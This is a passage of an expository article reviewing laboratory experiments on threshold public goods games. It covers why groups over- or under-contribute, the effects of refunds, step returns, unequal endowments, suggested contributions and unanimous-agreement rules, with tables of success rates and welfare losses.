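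Suleiman and Rapoport (1992), in *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution*, asked participants what they expected the others to contribute and compared two models. In one, players maximise their expected payoff, as in the example. In the other, they pay an equitable share. According to Alberti and colleagues, contributions were partly consistent with both models, but neither predicted them accurately. Rapoport and Suleiman (1993), in *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players*, gave players different endowments and found that some followed an equity principle, some maximised expected payoff and others did neither. Insurance is therefore a plausible motive for some players but cannot be the whole explanation.

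Two people with the same expectations may still contribute differently because one cares more about the group. To separate these influences, Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram (1996), in *Value Orientations, Expectations and Voluntary Contributions in Public Goods*, measured participants' expectations independently of their value orientation, the weight they gave to other people's payoffs. Their methods rewarded honest answers.

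Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram (2001), in *Expectation Formation in Step-Level Public Good Games*, then studied how the expectations form. They compared beliefs in a threshold game with beliefs in a game against nature, where there are no other players to outguess. The results fitted a "naive Bayesian" model, in which people learn from what they have observed without thinking about others' strategies. Such players would not foresee that everyone else is about to cut back too, which is the mistake behind the swings in the example.

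However, the participants gave no special weight to early or recent rounds, whereas the players in the example considered only the last one. A player who weighted the original expectation of 15 and the observed 18 equally would expect between 16 and 17 tokens from the others. Giving 5 is a best reply to either number, and if everyone did so, the group would hit the threshold. The example therefore probably overstates how much totals swing among people who learn this way.

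Players must also believe that their own contribution could matter. Abele and Stasser describe a 1989 experiment by Norbert Kerr in which participants could give $10 or nothing, and everyone received $20 if enough people gave. Participants in larger groups thought their own contribution mattered less and gave less often. Insurance is therefore a more likely cause of over-contribution in a group of four or five than in a large group.

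### Rounding up

With four players and a threshold of 22 tokens, an equal share is 5.5, but players can only give whole tokens. If all four round up to 6, the group collects 24. If all round down to 5, it collects 20 and misses the threshold. To reach exactly 22 with contributions of 5 and 6, two players must give 5 and two must give 6, and they have no way of agreeing who gives more.

Rounding up is sensible here. Suppose the good is worth 11 tokens to each player, so that the step return is still 2. If each player tosses a coin to decide whether to give 5 or 6, the group hits the threshold 37.5% of the time, exceeds it 31% of the time and falls short 31% of the time. The average welfare loss is almost 14 tokens. If everyone gives 6, the loss is always 2 tokens. Each player would prefer to give 4 if the others were certain to give 6, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, but it is an obvious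 one to aim for.

Any excess caused by rounding should disappear when the threshold divides evenly among the players or when they can give half tokens. Grund and Monschau found that groups gave exactly the threshold amount about twice as often when it was 20 as when it was 22.

### Fairness and the pleasure of giving

A player who thinks it fair to give an equal share will give 5 tokens even when they expect the others to reach the threshold without them. If another player gave extra tokens in case others fell short, the total then exceeds the threshold. Fairness alone does not cause an excess if everyone has the same idea of it and the threshold divides evenly among the players.

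People can disagree about what is fair when their means differ. Suppose the endowments are 14, 10, 10 and 6 tokens, and the threshold is still 20. The group collects exactly enough if everyone gives half of their endowment (7, 5, 5 and 3) or if everyone gives 5. But if the richest player gives half and the poorest gives 5, the group collects 22, and if the richest gives 5 and the poorest gives half, it collects 18 and fails. In Rapoport and Suleiman's experiment, people with different endowments gave the same proportion of them on average, although not everyone followed an equity principle.

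People also have less reason to avoid giving more than the equal share than to avoid giving less. In *Full Agreement and the Provision of Threshold Public Goods*, Alberti and Cartwright (2016) use a strict test, under which a group could be expected to follow a recommendation only if anyone who departs from it makes every member worse off, including themselves. They show that no recommendation passes this test in the standard threshold game. A player who gives 6 tokens instead of 5 loses one, but the other three players are no worse off and have no reason to object.

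Economists call the pleasure of giving itself "warm glow", and experimenters have reported signs of it in all-or-nothing threshold games. If each token given brings a player pleasure worth 0.3 tokens, the net cost of giving an extra token is only 0.7, so it is worth giving if it raises the chance of success by more than 7 percentage points instead of 10. In the example, the seventh token is then clearly worthwhile.

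Concern for the others' payoffs has a similar effect. A player who values each of the other three players' tokens at a fifth of their own values the project at 16 tokens instead of 10, so they will give another token if it raises the chance of success by at least 6.25 percentage points. A player who values everyone's tokens equally needs a rise of only 2.5 points, the same as the group's rule.

The motives lead to different behavior when a player learns that the others have already reached the threshold. Someone who would give extra in case others fell short, or who cares about the others' payoffs, now has no reason to give anything. A player who enjoys giving or wants to pay a fair share may still contribute.

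### Misunderstandings and slips

Some players may believe that surplus tokens make the project better. This is reasonable, since contributions beyond the threshold do earn a further return in some versions of the game that Abele and Stasser describe. If misunderstanding caused most of the excess, most of it should come from players who cannot answer questions about the rules, and it should shrink with practice. Grund and Monschau admitted only people who had answered such questions correctly. In the four treatments that introduced a suggested contribution, groups still exceeded the threshold in about half of the first ten rounds, before they had seen any suggestion.

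Players who understand the rules can also make careless mistakes. In the linear game, a selfish player should give nothing, so any mistake counts as giving too much. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) note that over-contribution is small or absent in public goods experiments where people can err in both directions. The threshold game allows errors in both directions, because a player who intends to give 5 can just as easily give 4 or 6.

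Small slips can stop a group from meeting the threshold exactly. Suppose the threshold is 20 and each of four players intends to give 5, but gives 4 one time in ten and 6 one time in ten. The group then gives exactly 20 only 49% of the time, and falls short as often as it exceeds 20. In the refund versions of Alberti and colleagues' game, players gave more than needed in a successful group 2,014 times, and were in a group that fell short 1,365 times. Slips equally common in both directions would not produce such a difference.

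Upward and downward slips need not be equally common, however. When the others give exactly 15, a player who gives 6 by mistake loses 1 token, while a player who gives 4 saves 1 and loses 10. If people take more care to avoid the larger loss, most of the remaining slips will be upward. The resulting excess looks much like insurance, but experimenters can tell the two apart by looking at what players expected, since a player who was sure of the others' total had nothing to insure against. Slips should also make a player's choices vary between rounds even when the situation and the player's beliefs stay the same.

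### Waste or reasonable insurance?

Alberti and colleagues say that a player has over-contributed when the group passed the threshold and that player would have earned more by giving less. If four players each give 6 tokens toward a threshold of 20, all four have over-contributed by this standard, and the group has wasted 4 tokens.

But the players did not know the others' contributions when they chose. Suppose accidents push the group's actual total above or below its target by as much as 2 tokens, with the probabilities from the first example. A group that aims for exactly 20 fails 30% of the time, and its average welfare is 48. If it aims for 22, it always succeeds and averages 58. Even a group that aims for 28 averages 52, which is better than aiming for exactly 20 to avoid waste.

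Grund and Monschau's data can support arguments both for and against self-interest as the reason people give extra. They fitted a curve to participants' payoffs in the first ten rounds to estimate which contribution would have earned the most, given how the others behaved. With a threshold of 20, the best contribution was 4.25 tokens, less than the equal share of 5. With a threshold of 22, it was 4.74, less than the equal share of 5.5. Extra tokens therefore did not raise the payoffs of the people who gave them.

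But the loss was small, and the other members gained. By the same curve, a player facing a threshold of 20 who gave 6 tokens instead of 4.25 earned about half a token less per round. The chance of success rose from 81% to 93%, which was worth almost 4 tokens in total to the other three players. If the others' behaviour did not change, the group as a whole earned the most when a player gave about 6.6 tokens. These estimates are rough because contributions explained less than 8% of the variation in payoffs, and people who gave more may have been in groups that succeeded for other reasons.

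The calculation for one player does not justify everyone giving 6.6. If three players give 5 and one gives 7, the group has a margin of 2 tokens, which covers the whole risk in the example. If all four give 7, 6 of the 8 surplus tokens add nothing to the chance of success. A large excess also gives everyone a reason to cut back in the next round, possibly by too much. The margin is needed only because the players cannot rely on one another. If they could agree to give 5 each and trust everyone to do it, welfare would be 60.

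## Laboratory experiments on the basic game

Laboratory groups that know the threshold and get no outside help often fail to reach it, but how often depends heavily on the parameters the experimenters choose. Rauchdobler and colleagues report that Croson and Marks, in a review of earlier experiments, found success rates between 10% and 82%. Much of this variation reflects the good's value relative to its cost.

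### Early experiments with a free choice of amount

Most early experimenters let participants give either everything or nothing. In 1991 Mark Bagnoli, one of the two economists behind the streetlight theorem, and Michael McKee let them give any amount in each of 14 rounds, with a full refund if the group fell short. According to Cadsby and Maynes's *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (1999), several groups played at the same time and could compare their contributions after each round, so they may have competed with one another. Every group had the refund, so the experiment could not show what difference it made.

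In *Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution*, Suleiman and Rapoport had twelve groups of five play without a refund. Each participant could give any whole number of their five tokens. Groups succeeded less often at higher thresholds. Suleiman and Rapoport suggested that, with their parameters, groups do best when the equal share is half of each player's endowment, and they expected groups to give too much at lower thresholds and too little at higher ones. Cadsby and Maynes point out that one result does not fit, because at a threshold of 15 groups gave 10% too much even though the equal share was 3 tokens out of 5, more than half.

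Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker reported in 1989 that, without a refund, the height of the threshold made no difference in the later rounds. Cadsby and Maynes trace the conflict with Suleiman and Rapoport's result to the payoffs. Suleiman and Rapoport kept the value of the good fixed, so a higher threshold left each player a smaller gain. In the 1989 experiment, once the group reached the threshold, the good paid out in proportion to what the group gave, so a higher threshold brought each player a larger gain. Neither design could separate the effect of the threshold from that of the gain.

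### Forty-five groups of ten

Cadsby and Maynes therefore varied the two independently. They ran 45 sessions with economics and business students at two Canadian universities. Each session had one group of ten, and each player received 10 tokens per round. The threshold was 25, 50 or 75 tokens, and the good was worth between 5 and 85 tokens to each player. Forty groups played 25 rounds and five played 14. In some groups, players could contribute any number of their tokens, and in others they had to contribute all or none. Some groups got a full refund if they missed the threshold.

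Pooling the results that Cadsby and Maynes list for each group with a threshold of 50 gives these success rates:

| Value of the good to each player | All or nothing, no refund | Any amount, no refund | All or nothing, full refund | Any amount, full refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2% | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| 20 | 13% | 20% | 32% | 44% |
| 30 | 6% | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| 40 | 32% | 48% | not run | not run |

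Each percentage comes from only one to three groups, but the columns rank in the same order in every row. Letting players contribute any amount helped, and a refund helped more.

Cadsby and Maynes attribute the advantage of letting players give any amount to the possibility of equal shares. With a threshold of 50, all ten players can give 5 tokens each, but under all-or-nothing rules exactly five must give everything. In groups that stayed closer to the threshold than to zero throughout the last five rounds, 45% of players gave exactly the equal share in the first round. That fell to 24% in the last five rounds because many had adjusted to what the others gave. No group ever had all ten players give the equal share in the same round.

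The refund made little difference at a threshold of 25. At 50 it raised the group's contributions in the last five rounds by about 24 tokens, and at 75 by about 60. A higher threshold puts more of each player's money at risk, so the refund matters more.

Groups under identical rules could still differ widely in how often they provided the good. Of two groups with a threshold of 50, a value of 30 and no refund, one provided the good in 11 of 25 rounds and the other in only one. In the less successful group, two of the ten players contributed almost nothing throughout.

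Over repeated rounds, groups moved towards one of the two kinds of equilibrium. With a value of 7.5 tokens and no refund, one group's contributions fell from 39 tokens per round in the first five rounds to 0.3 in the last five, never reaching the threshold of 50. With values of 30 or 40, several groups were still giving about 50 tokens at the end. Cadsby and Maynes concluded that the decline towards zero often seen in repeated public goods games happens in the threshold game only when the gain from success is small.

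Exact provision did not always last either. Cadsby and Maynes were surprised by how often groups reached an equilibrium and then left it, especially when some members were paying more than others. They suspect that players cut back to make the others pay more. Cutting back from an equilibrium cannot benefit a player in a single round, but it may over 25 rounds.

### How much welfare these groups lost

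Cadsby and Maynes give each group's average contribution and its number of successes, which together determine the total welfare lost. How this splits into shortfall and excess also depends on how much the group collected in its failed rounds. That amount must lie between zero and the threshold, which limits each loss to a range. For four of the groups without a refund, the losses in tokens per round for the whole group were as follows:

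| Group | Successful rounds | Highest possible welfare | Lost to shortfall | Lost to excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50, value 7.5, any amount | 0 of 25 | 125 | 37 | 0 |
| Threshold 25, value 17.5, any amount | 16 of 25 | 250 | 54 to 63 | 2 to 11 |
| Threshold 50, value 40, any amount | 15 of 25 | 450 | 140 to 160 | 1 to 21 |
| Threshold 50, value 85, all or nothing | 23 of 25 | 900 | 64 to 67 | 12 to 15 |

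The group with a value of 7.5 would have lost 25 tokens per round if nobody had contributed. It lost another 12 per round in contributions to a project that never went ahead. The group with a threshold of 25 gave 27 tokens on average but still fell short in nine rounds, because a surplus in one round could not make up for a deficit in another.

The all-or-nothing group with a value of 85 over-contributed the most. Five contributors were enough to meet the threshold, but on average more than six contributed. Even so, the two rounds in which the group missed the threshold cost more than four times as much as all the surplus contributions in the other 23 rounds.

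A refund reduces the loss from shortfall by returning failed contributions and by making groups fail less often. With a value of 7.5 and a refund, one group kept its offers between 45 and 49 tokens throughout and succeeded in 7 of 25 rounds. It lost 18 tokens per round to shortfalls, half as much as the group without a refund. Cadsby and Maynes say that players still tried to get away with giving less, but the refund kept the others from giving up in response.

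### Step return against net reward

Croson and Marks argued that players respond to the step return, the ratio of the group's benefit to the threshold. Their own experiment compared low, medium and high step returns, and participants contributed more when the step return was higher. Cadsby and Maynes looked instead at the net reward, the value of the good to a player minus the equal share. In the four-player example, the net reward is 5 and the step return is 2.

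The two measures are closely related:

step return = 1 + *n* × net reward / *T*

The net reward and the step return rise and fall together when only the value of the good changes, but they can move differently when the threshold changes. Suppose the threshold in the four-player example is 100 instead of 20, the good is worth 30 to each player, and everyone can afford an equal share of 25. The net reward is still 5, but the step return falls to 1.2. A player must now risk 25 tokens to gain 5, instead of 5 tokens to gain 5.

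Cadsby and Maynes's groups allow a direct comparison, because they had the same net rewards at different thresholds. These are the success rates when players could give any amount and had no refund, with the step return in brackets:

| Net reward | Threshold 25 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8% (2.0) | 0% (1.5) | 8% (1.3) |
| 15 | 64% (7.0) | 20% (4.0) | 0% (3.0) |
| 25 | 52% (11.0) | 24% (6.0) | 16% (4.3) |

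With a net reward of 15 or 25, groups succeeded less often as the threshold rose and the step return fell. Cadsby and Maynes treated the threshold and the net reward as separate influences, but the step return combines them in one number. It also gives a simple explanation of the 1989 result, because the step return in that experiment was 1.2 at every threshold.

The two pairs of authors then studied the question together and published the results in 2008 as an "adversarial collaboration", a joint study by researchers who disagree. They found that the step return was the best predictor overall. The net reward had some additional effect, with a higher net reward making success less likely among inexperienced participants and more likely among experienced ones.

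The formula may explain the negative effect. At a fixed step return, the net reward can grow only if the equal share grows too, so players must risk more. Newcomers may notice the risk first, while people who have learned to rely on their group may notice the larger gain. The 1999 sessions, all with newcomers, fit the explanation for newcomers. At a step return of 8 without a refund, groups that could give any amount succeeded in 64% of rounds when the net reward was 17.5, and in 48% when it was 35.

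The same sessions also test Feige's formula for predicting success rates. For ten players without a refund, the formula predicts success rates of 7% at a step return of 2 and 21% at a step return of 8. Groups that could give any amount succeeded in 8% and 55% of rounds, respectively. The prediction is close at the low return but far too low at the high one, perhaps because the formula does not account for learning over many rounds or for players who make up for someone else's missing contribution.

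### Adding a threshold to a linear game

A fundraiser might set a threshold to encourage giving even when the project does not need one. Rauchdobler and colleagues tested this idea with groups of three students at the University of Innsbruck. Each student had 20 points, and each point given to the project earned every member half a point. In some versions the project paid out only if the group gave at least 21, 39 or 57 of its 60 points. Contributions above the threshold still earned the usual return, so the threshold added only the risk of a shortfall. Students made one decision for each threshold and saw no results until the end.

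Without a refund, groups reached a threshold of 21 in 75% of cases, 39 in 58% and 57 in 17%. Students' average contribution rose from 6.4 points with no threshold to 14.5 with a threshold of 57, but reaching that threshold required an average of 19. Average payoffs were 23.2 points without a threshold, 23.0 with a threshold of 21 and 20.3 with a threshold of 39. With a threshold of 57, they fell to less than half the payoff without a threshold, although anyone could have kept 20 points by giving nothing.

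The step return was 1.5 at all three thresholds, so it cannot explain the fall in success. The net reward rose with the threshold, from 3.5 to 9.5 points. A 2008 study by the rival authors likewise found that newcomers did worse when the net reward was higher.

Rauchdobler and colleagues also asked students to predict what the others would give and paid them for correct answers. On average, students overestimated the other two's total contribution by 2.1 points. Depending on the refund rule, between 51% and 65% of students gave more than would have been best for them if their predictions had been right, and very few gave less. This supports the idea that people give extra as insurance, but the students lost only half a point for each point given beyond the threshold, compared with a whole point in the standard game.

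Success in earlier rounds can make a demanding threshold easier to reach. In *One Step at a Time*, Asher, Casaburi and colleagues (2008) had groups of four play ten rounds with thresholds that rose from 10 to 100 points, fell from 100 to 10 or stayed at 55. Each player had 25 points per round. If the group reached the threshold, the project paid each member 1.6 times the average contribution. If it didn't, members lost what they had contributed. Players learned only whether the group had succeeded. Almost 60% of groups in the rising sequence reached the threshold of 60, compared with 10% in the falling sequence.

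Early failure seems to cause most of the gap. Every participant played all three sequences, in different orders and with a new group each time. In the first sequence they played, groups with rising thresholds earned about as much at 50 and 60 points as groups with a constant threshold of 55, while groups with falling thresholds earned much less. Asher and colleagues saw signs that players carried the bad experience into their next group, which might explain why the advantage of rising thresholds shrank in later sequences. They called for a larger sample to confirm the result.

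### Students and small stakes

The sums at stake in these experiments are small. Cadsby and Maynes set the exchange rate in each session so that the average of the payoffs from giving nothing and from exact provision was about 28 Canadian dollars. When the threshold was 50 and the good was worth 11 tokens, an equal share in a 25-round session cost each player about 44 cents per round. When the good was worth 40 tokens, each token was worth fewer cents and the equal share cost only 21 cents. Raising the value of the good in tokens therefore also made contributing cheaper in dollars. The step return avoids this problem because it is a ratio, so it does not depend on the exchange rate.

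Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether changing one rule changes what people do. The experimenter decides what the good is worth to each player, so researchers can calculate the welfare loss exactly, which is rarely possible for a real bridge or streetlight. The success rates are much less transferable to real projects, because students are spending money they have just received and the endowment limits how much a group can over-contribute.

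If hundreds of dollars were at stake, people might take more care to avoid a shortfall, or they might be more afraid of losing the money and give nothing. Students may also behave differently from other adults. Cadsby and Maynes tested this in a separate experiment, comparing economics and business students with nurses in a threshold game.

### Unequal players

Rapoport and Suleiman found in *Incremental contribution in step-level public goods games with asymmetric players* that groups whose members had different endowments succeeded less often than groups with equal endowments. Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) examined why in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*. In their experiment, 558 participants played in pairs for 20 rounds without a refund, then another 20 with a new partner and in the opposite role. In the equal pairs, each player had 24 tokens, the threshold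 was 24 and the good was worth 20 to each.

These equal pairs succeeded in about 90% of rounds, although the step return was only 1.7. Cadsby and Maynes's groups of ten rarely succeeded at similar step returns. A player in a pair has only one other person to predict and can see after every round what that person did.

Unequal endowments made the problem harder, because players can again disagree about what is fair. Suppose one player has 36 tokens, the other has 12 and the threshold is still 24. If both give half of their tokens (18 and 6), or both give 12, they hit the threshold exactly. If they follow different rules, they miss it:

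- If the richer player gives 12 and the poorer gives 6, the total is 18. The pair falls short and loses 34 tokens of welfare.
- If the richer player gives 18 and the poorer gives 12, the total is 30. The pair overshoots and loses 6 tokens.

Spycher and Winkler (2026), in *Efficiency versus Equity in a Threshold Public Goods Game*, call this kind of problem "coordination ambiguity". Focal points coincide only when players are equal.

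In the experiment, pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often than other pairs and needed more rounds to coordinate. Results were similar whether the richer player had twice or three times as much. In about a quarter of these pairs, the players settled on each giving half of their endowment. Others settled on equal amounts, a division between these two, or nothing. Pairs usually failed because the richer player or both players gave less than half. The poorer player alone was responsible for only a small minority of failures. When asked afterwards which division was fairest, most participants chose equal proportions, which suggests that some richer players gave less than they considered fair.

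Success and exact provision both became more common over the 20 rounds in every version of the game. Wang and colleagues also saw some players cut their contributions after the pair had found an exact division, probably hoping their partner would make up the difference.

In other pairs the players had equal endowments, but one player's tokens counted two or three times as much towards the threshold. These pairs succeeded about as often as pairs of equals, and most players gave half of their endowment. Equal contributions wasted money even when they met the threshold exactly. When one player's tokens counted triple, a pair contributing equally needed 12 tokens each, or 24 in total, but the more productive player could have reached the threshold alone with 16. Few pairs accepted this arrangement, which would have saved 8 tokens but left one player bearing the whole cost.

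Inequality looks more favourable in theory. *Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players* (An, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models players who differ in their endowments, their productivity and what the good is worth to them. It assumes that each player values the good at least as much as their whole endowment. Everyone giving nothing is then an equilibrium only if no player could profitably reach the threshold alone. The more players differ in how much they can contribute, the more likely it is that one of them can, so inequality makes this equilibrium rarer. Differences in what the good is worth have almost no effect on the equilibria in the model. The pairs in the 2023 experiment always valued the good equally, so it did not test that conclusion.

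The experiments show how hard it is for people to agree on one of the equilibria described by the theorem. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) had more than 1,600 students in Beijing play either the linear or the threshold game. They added two kinds of pairs to the earlier ones. In "aligned" pairs the richer player was also more productive, and in "misaligned" pairs the poorer player was more productive.

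In the linear game, aligned pairs, in which the richer player's tokens were worth more to the pair, earned the largest gains. Players in these pairs tended to match what their partner had given in the previous round, and they gave about 70% of their tokens to the project, compared with about 55% in misaligned pairs. In the threshold game, pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often and earned less than pairs of equals, whether or not the richer player was more productive. Pairs often gave too much or too little in the first few rounds. Matching the partner did not help much in this game, because the more one player gives, the less the other needs to give to reach the threshold.

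The two studies are not independent, since the data for three of the five kinds of pair in the 2026 threshold game come from the 2023 experiment. Unlike the Innsbruck experiment, the 2026 comparison does not isolate the effect of a threshold, because the two Beijing games also differed in how they paid out.

The new evidence on group size comes from another 276 students who played the threshold game in groups of four. Each group had two players of each type, so twice as many people had to agree on a division. Pairs with unequal endowments had done badly mainly in the early rounds, but unequally endowed groups of four had low success rates throughout the 20 rounds, and repetition did not bring them close to the groups of equals.

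## Experiments on equal shares, suggested amounts and competing projects

Players who know the threshold still have to settle who pays what, and in most experiments they cannot talk. Schelling used a few questions to show how focal points help people in this position. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if they could not contact each other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In another question, two people each claimed part of $100 and received the amounts they claimed only if these added up to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

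Like the $100 question, the threshold game has many exact divisions but only one that treats everyone alike. The equal share works less well in the threshold game, as Cadsby and Maynes's groups of ten showed. Schelling's respondents answered once and had to match only one other person, whereas players in a threshold game must coordinate with several others and can change their contributions after every round.

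### Thresholds that divide evenly

Grund and Monschau tested the effect of an equal share by letting some groups split the cost equally and making this impossible for others. They recruited 220 people, nearly all students, who played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. Two of the five treatments used the numbers of the four-player example, with a threshold of 20. The other three changed only the threshold, to 22 tokens, and the value of the good, to 11, which kept the step return at 2 but prevented an equal split. After every round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings.

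During the first ten rounds, nobody suggested how much to give:

| Threshold | Success rate | Exact provision | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.6% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| 22 | 80.9% | 21.2% | 59.7% | 19.1% |

Groups without an equal share reached the threshold about as often as groups with one, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.81). But they usually paid more than they needed to, and the difference in exact provision is probably not chance (p = 0.04).

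Both success rates are far above the 8% that Cadsby and Maynes's groups of ten reached at the same step return and the 21% that Feige's formula predicts for a group of four. The smaller groups and the chance to adjust after every round probably helped.

### Suggested amounts

Before round 11, players in four of the five treatments read a list of how much each group member should give. Grund and Monschau call the list a "rule", but nobody enforced it, and the message to players described it as a kind of guideline. The suggested amounts added up to the threshold in two treatments and to 2 tokens more in the other two. The control group continued without a list.

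| Threshold | Suggested amounts | Suggested total | Exact provision, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 83.6% |
| 22 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 22 | 87.3% |
| 20 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 22 | 47.3% |
| 22 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 22.7% |
| 22 | none | none | 31.8% |

Groups whose list of suggested contributions added up to the threshold hit it exactly in 85.5% of rounds, compared with 35.0% for groups whose list added up to more. The two kinds of group reached the threshold about equally often, in 93.6% and 93.2% of rounds. When the list matched the threshold, groups with a threshold of 22 did as well as those with a threshold of 20, because the list specified which two players would each give an extra token.

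An employer or fundraiser might ask for more than necessary in case some people ignore the request. In this experiment, doing so did not raise the success rate, partly because people followed the larger requests less often. Players gave at least the suggested amount in 87% of decisions, but those in groups asked for too much did so about 18 percentage points less often than the others. The clearest comparison is between the two treatments with the same suggested contributions of 5, 5, 6 and 6. Players followed these suggestions about 21 points less often when the threshold was 20 than when it was 22. They were therefore reacting to the surplus as well as the size of the request, although players asked for 6 also complied less than players asked for 5. Hardly anyone gave more than the suggested amount.

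In a questionnaire afterwards, people who had received an inflated request were less inclined to say that people should follow it. This attitude accounted for about a third of the difference in compliance. Self-interest may explain some of the rest, since a player who expects the others to give the inflated amounts can keep a token or two without endangering the project.

Grund and Monschau estimated the contribution that would have earned an individual the most, as they had for the first ten rounds. With a threshold of 20, the inflated list lowered this amount from 4.25 to 3.82 tokens. With a threshold of 22 and a request for 6 each, it rose from 4.74 to 5.39. They conclude that inflated requests are more promising where no equal share is available. However, the estimates are weak because contributions explained about 10% of the variation in payoffs in the first case and 1% in the second.

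### How much the suggestions achieved

Success rose from 83.0% to 93.4% in the groups that received a list, but it also rose from 78.2% to 88.2% in the control group, which received nothing. Because both gains are about 10 percentage points, practice or the fresh start in round 11 could account for the whole increase in the groups with a list.

Exact provision rose by 28 points with a list and by 13 without one. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant in Grund and Monschau's difference-in-differences test (p = 0.21). However, the test had only 11 control groups and pooled matching lists with inflated ones, which appear to work in opposite directions. At a threshold of 22, exact provision in the last ten rounds was 87% with a matching list, 32% with no list and 23% with an inflated one. There is therefore strong evidence that a matching list produces less excess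 than an inflated one, but the evidence that lists in general work better than no list is not strong.

Grund and Monschau do not report welfare losses, but these can be roughly estimated from their figures. For groups with a threshold of 22, they give the average total contribution and the success rate, which together determine the total loss. The split between failure and excess depends on the size of a typical excess, assumed here to be 2 tokens. The reported averages then imply a typical shortfall of about 5 tokens in the first ten rounds, 3 after a list and 14 in the control groups' last ten rounds. The table uses the same excess and shortfall sizes for groups with a threshold of 20.

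| Groups | Estimated loss to failure | Estimated loss to excess |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 20, rounds 1–10, no list | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Threshold 22, rounds 1–10, no list | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Threshold 22, rounds 11–20, no list | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Either threshold, matching list | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Either threshold, inflated list | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The losses are in tokens per round for the whole group, out of a possible 60 or 62. If a typical excess in the second row were 3 tokens instead of 2, about 0.6 tokens of the loss would move from failure to excess and the total would stay the same.

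Excess was much more common than failure in most of these groups, but failure caused larger losses in every row. The control groups' total loss fell from about 10 tokens per round in the first half to about 5 in the second, although they received no suggestions.

By this estimate, an inflated list wasted about 1 token more per round than a matching one. Since each failure cost the group about 39 tokens, a rise in the success rate of just under 3 percentage points would have offset this waste. With 22 groups on each side, the experiment could not reliably detect a gain that small. Grund and Monschau also note that their margin was modest and that a larger one might affect success.

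Croson and Marks had earlier found, in *The effect of recommended contributions in the voluntary provision of public goods* (2001), that recommending amounts significantly increased the chance of efficient provision when players valued the good differently, but the effect was less clear when they all valued it equally. Alberti and Cartwright reported that recommending the equal share made no difference to the success rate of groups of identical players. It raised the success rate of groups of unequal players from 48% to 57%, about the same as for identical players. Most participants did not give the recommended amount.

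One explanation is that identical players can see the equal share without help, while unequal players can see several fair divisions and need someone to pick one. The list of 5, 5, 6 and 6 may have helped for the same reason, since several divisions were otherwise equally obvious.

### Requiring everyone to agree

A recommendation leaves each player free to give a token less and hope the others will cover it. Alberti and Cartwright studied a rule that removes this option. Each player writes down what every member of the group should give, and the group gets the good only if everyone writes the same list and its total reaches the threshold. Otherwise everyone keeps their tokens.

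The equal share fails their strict test in the standard game. It passes under the agreement rule, where departing from it hurts everyone, provided that players cannot tell one another apart. Suppose one player in the four-player example proposes to give 2 tokens while the others give 6 each. The group can agree only if each of the other three independently picks the proposer as the person to pay less. Each has a one-in-three chance of doing so, so all three do so one time in 27. The proposer's expected payoff is about 10.3 tokens, compared with 15 from the equal share.

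Their general condition for the equal share to pass is:

*T*/(*nv*) < 1 − (1/(*n* − 1))^(*n* − 1)

The left side is 1 divided by the step return. With four players, the condition holds whenever the step return is above about 1.04. With three players, the step return must be above 1.33, because a match by chance is more likely.

They then ran an experiment with 215 participants at the University of Kent. Groups of five played three parts of ten rounds, with new groups in each part, a threshold of 125 tokens and a good worth 50 to each player. Everyone had 55 tokens in the first part. In the third, three players had 25 tokens each and two had 100. To separate the effect of agreement from that of communication, some groups wrote the same lists without having to agree. In these groups, only the amount a player listed for himself or herself counted, and the other amounts served as a message. In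 some sessions, players did not know which member had which endowment.

| Rule | Endowments | Part 1, rounds 1–5 | Part 1, rounds 6–10 | Part 3, rounds 1–5 | Part 3, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists as messages | visible | 73% | 53% | 33% | 28% |
| Agreement required | visible | 17% | 53% | 37% | 73% |
| Lists as messages | hidden | 44% | 52% | 68% | 80% |
| Agreement required | hidden | 20% | 47% | 57% | 87% |

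Almost no group reached agreement in the first round, but groups succeeded more often as each part went on. Once a group had agreed, it was much more likely to keep succeeding. About half of the groups under the agreement rule never failed again after their first success, compared with 6 of the 51 groups that used lists only as messages.

The advantage in the final rounds was large when endowments were visible and small when they were hidden. Over all 30 rounds, the groups that had to agree succeeded less often than the others, 45% against 49% with visible endowments and 51% against 58% with hidden ones. The rule therefore suits groups that will face the same decision many times. It also requires an institution that can block the project unless everyone agrees. Alberti and Cartwright give the example of an apartment building whose residents must all consent to an alteration.

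Most groups that succeeded settled on the equal share, even in the third part. There, the three poorest players each gave all 25 of their tokens and ended with 50, while the two richest each ended with 125.

In the first part, some groups agreed to give more than the threshold of 125 tokens, with each player contributing 30 or 40 tokens for a total of 150 or 200. Alberti and Cartwright suspect that players wanted to be on the safe side. They count only exact divisions as equilibria in which the group gets the good, but under their rules an agreed excess is stable too. A player who reduces only his or her own listed contribution breaks the agreement, and the whole group loses the project. In the standard game, any single player can cut an excess, but here all five must change their lists together.

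### Several projects for the same donors

A group can also agree on the amounts and still fail because its members support different projects. Suppose the four players in the example face two identical projects, each with a threshold of 20. If all four give 5 tokens and choose a project at random, they all choose the same one only one time in eight. With four projects, they do so one time in 64. Otherwise no project reaches its threshold, although the 20 tokens would have been enough for one.

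Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, studied this problem with reference to websites such as Kiva, where people lend small sums to businesses in developing countries. They counted 40 requests on Kiva for less than $350 to stock one-person clothing shops, many of them nearly identical. In their laboratory in Bologna, 240 participants played 12 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each participant had 55 tokens per round, which they could keep for 2 points each or put into projects.

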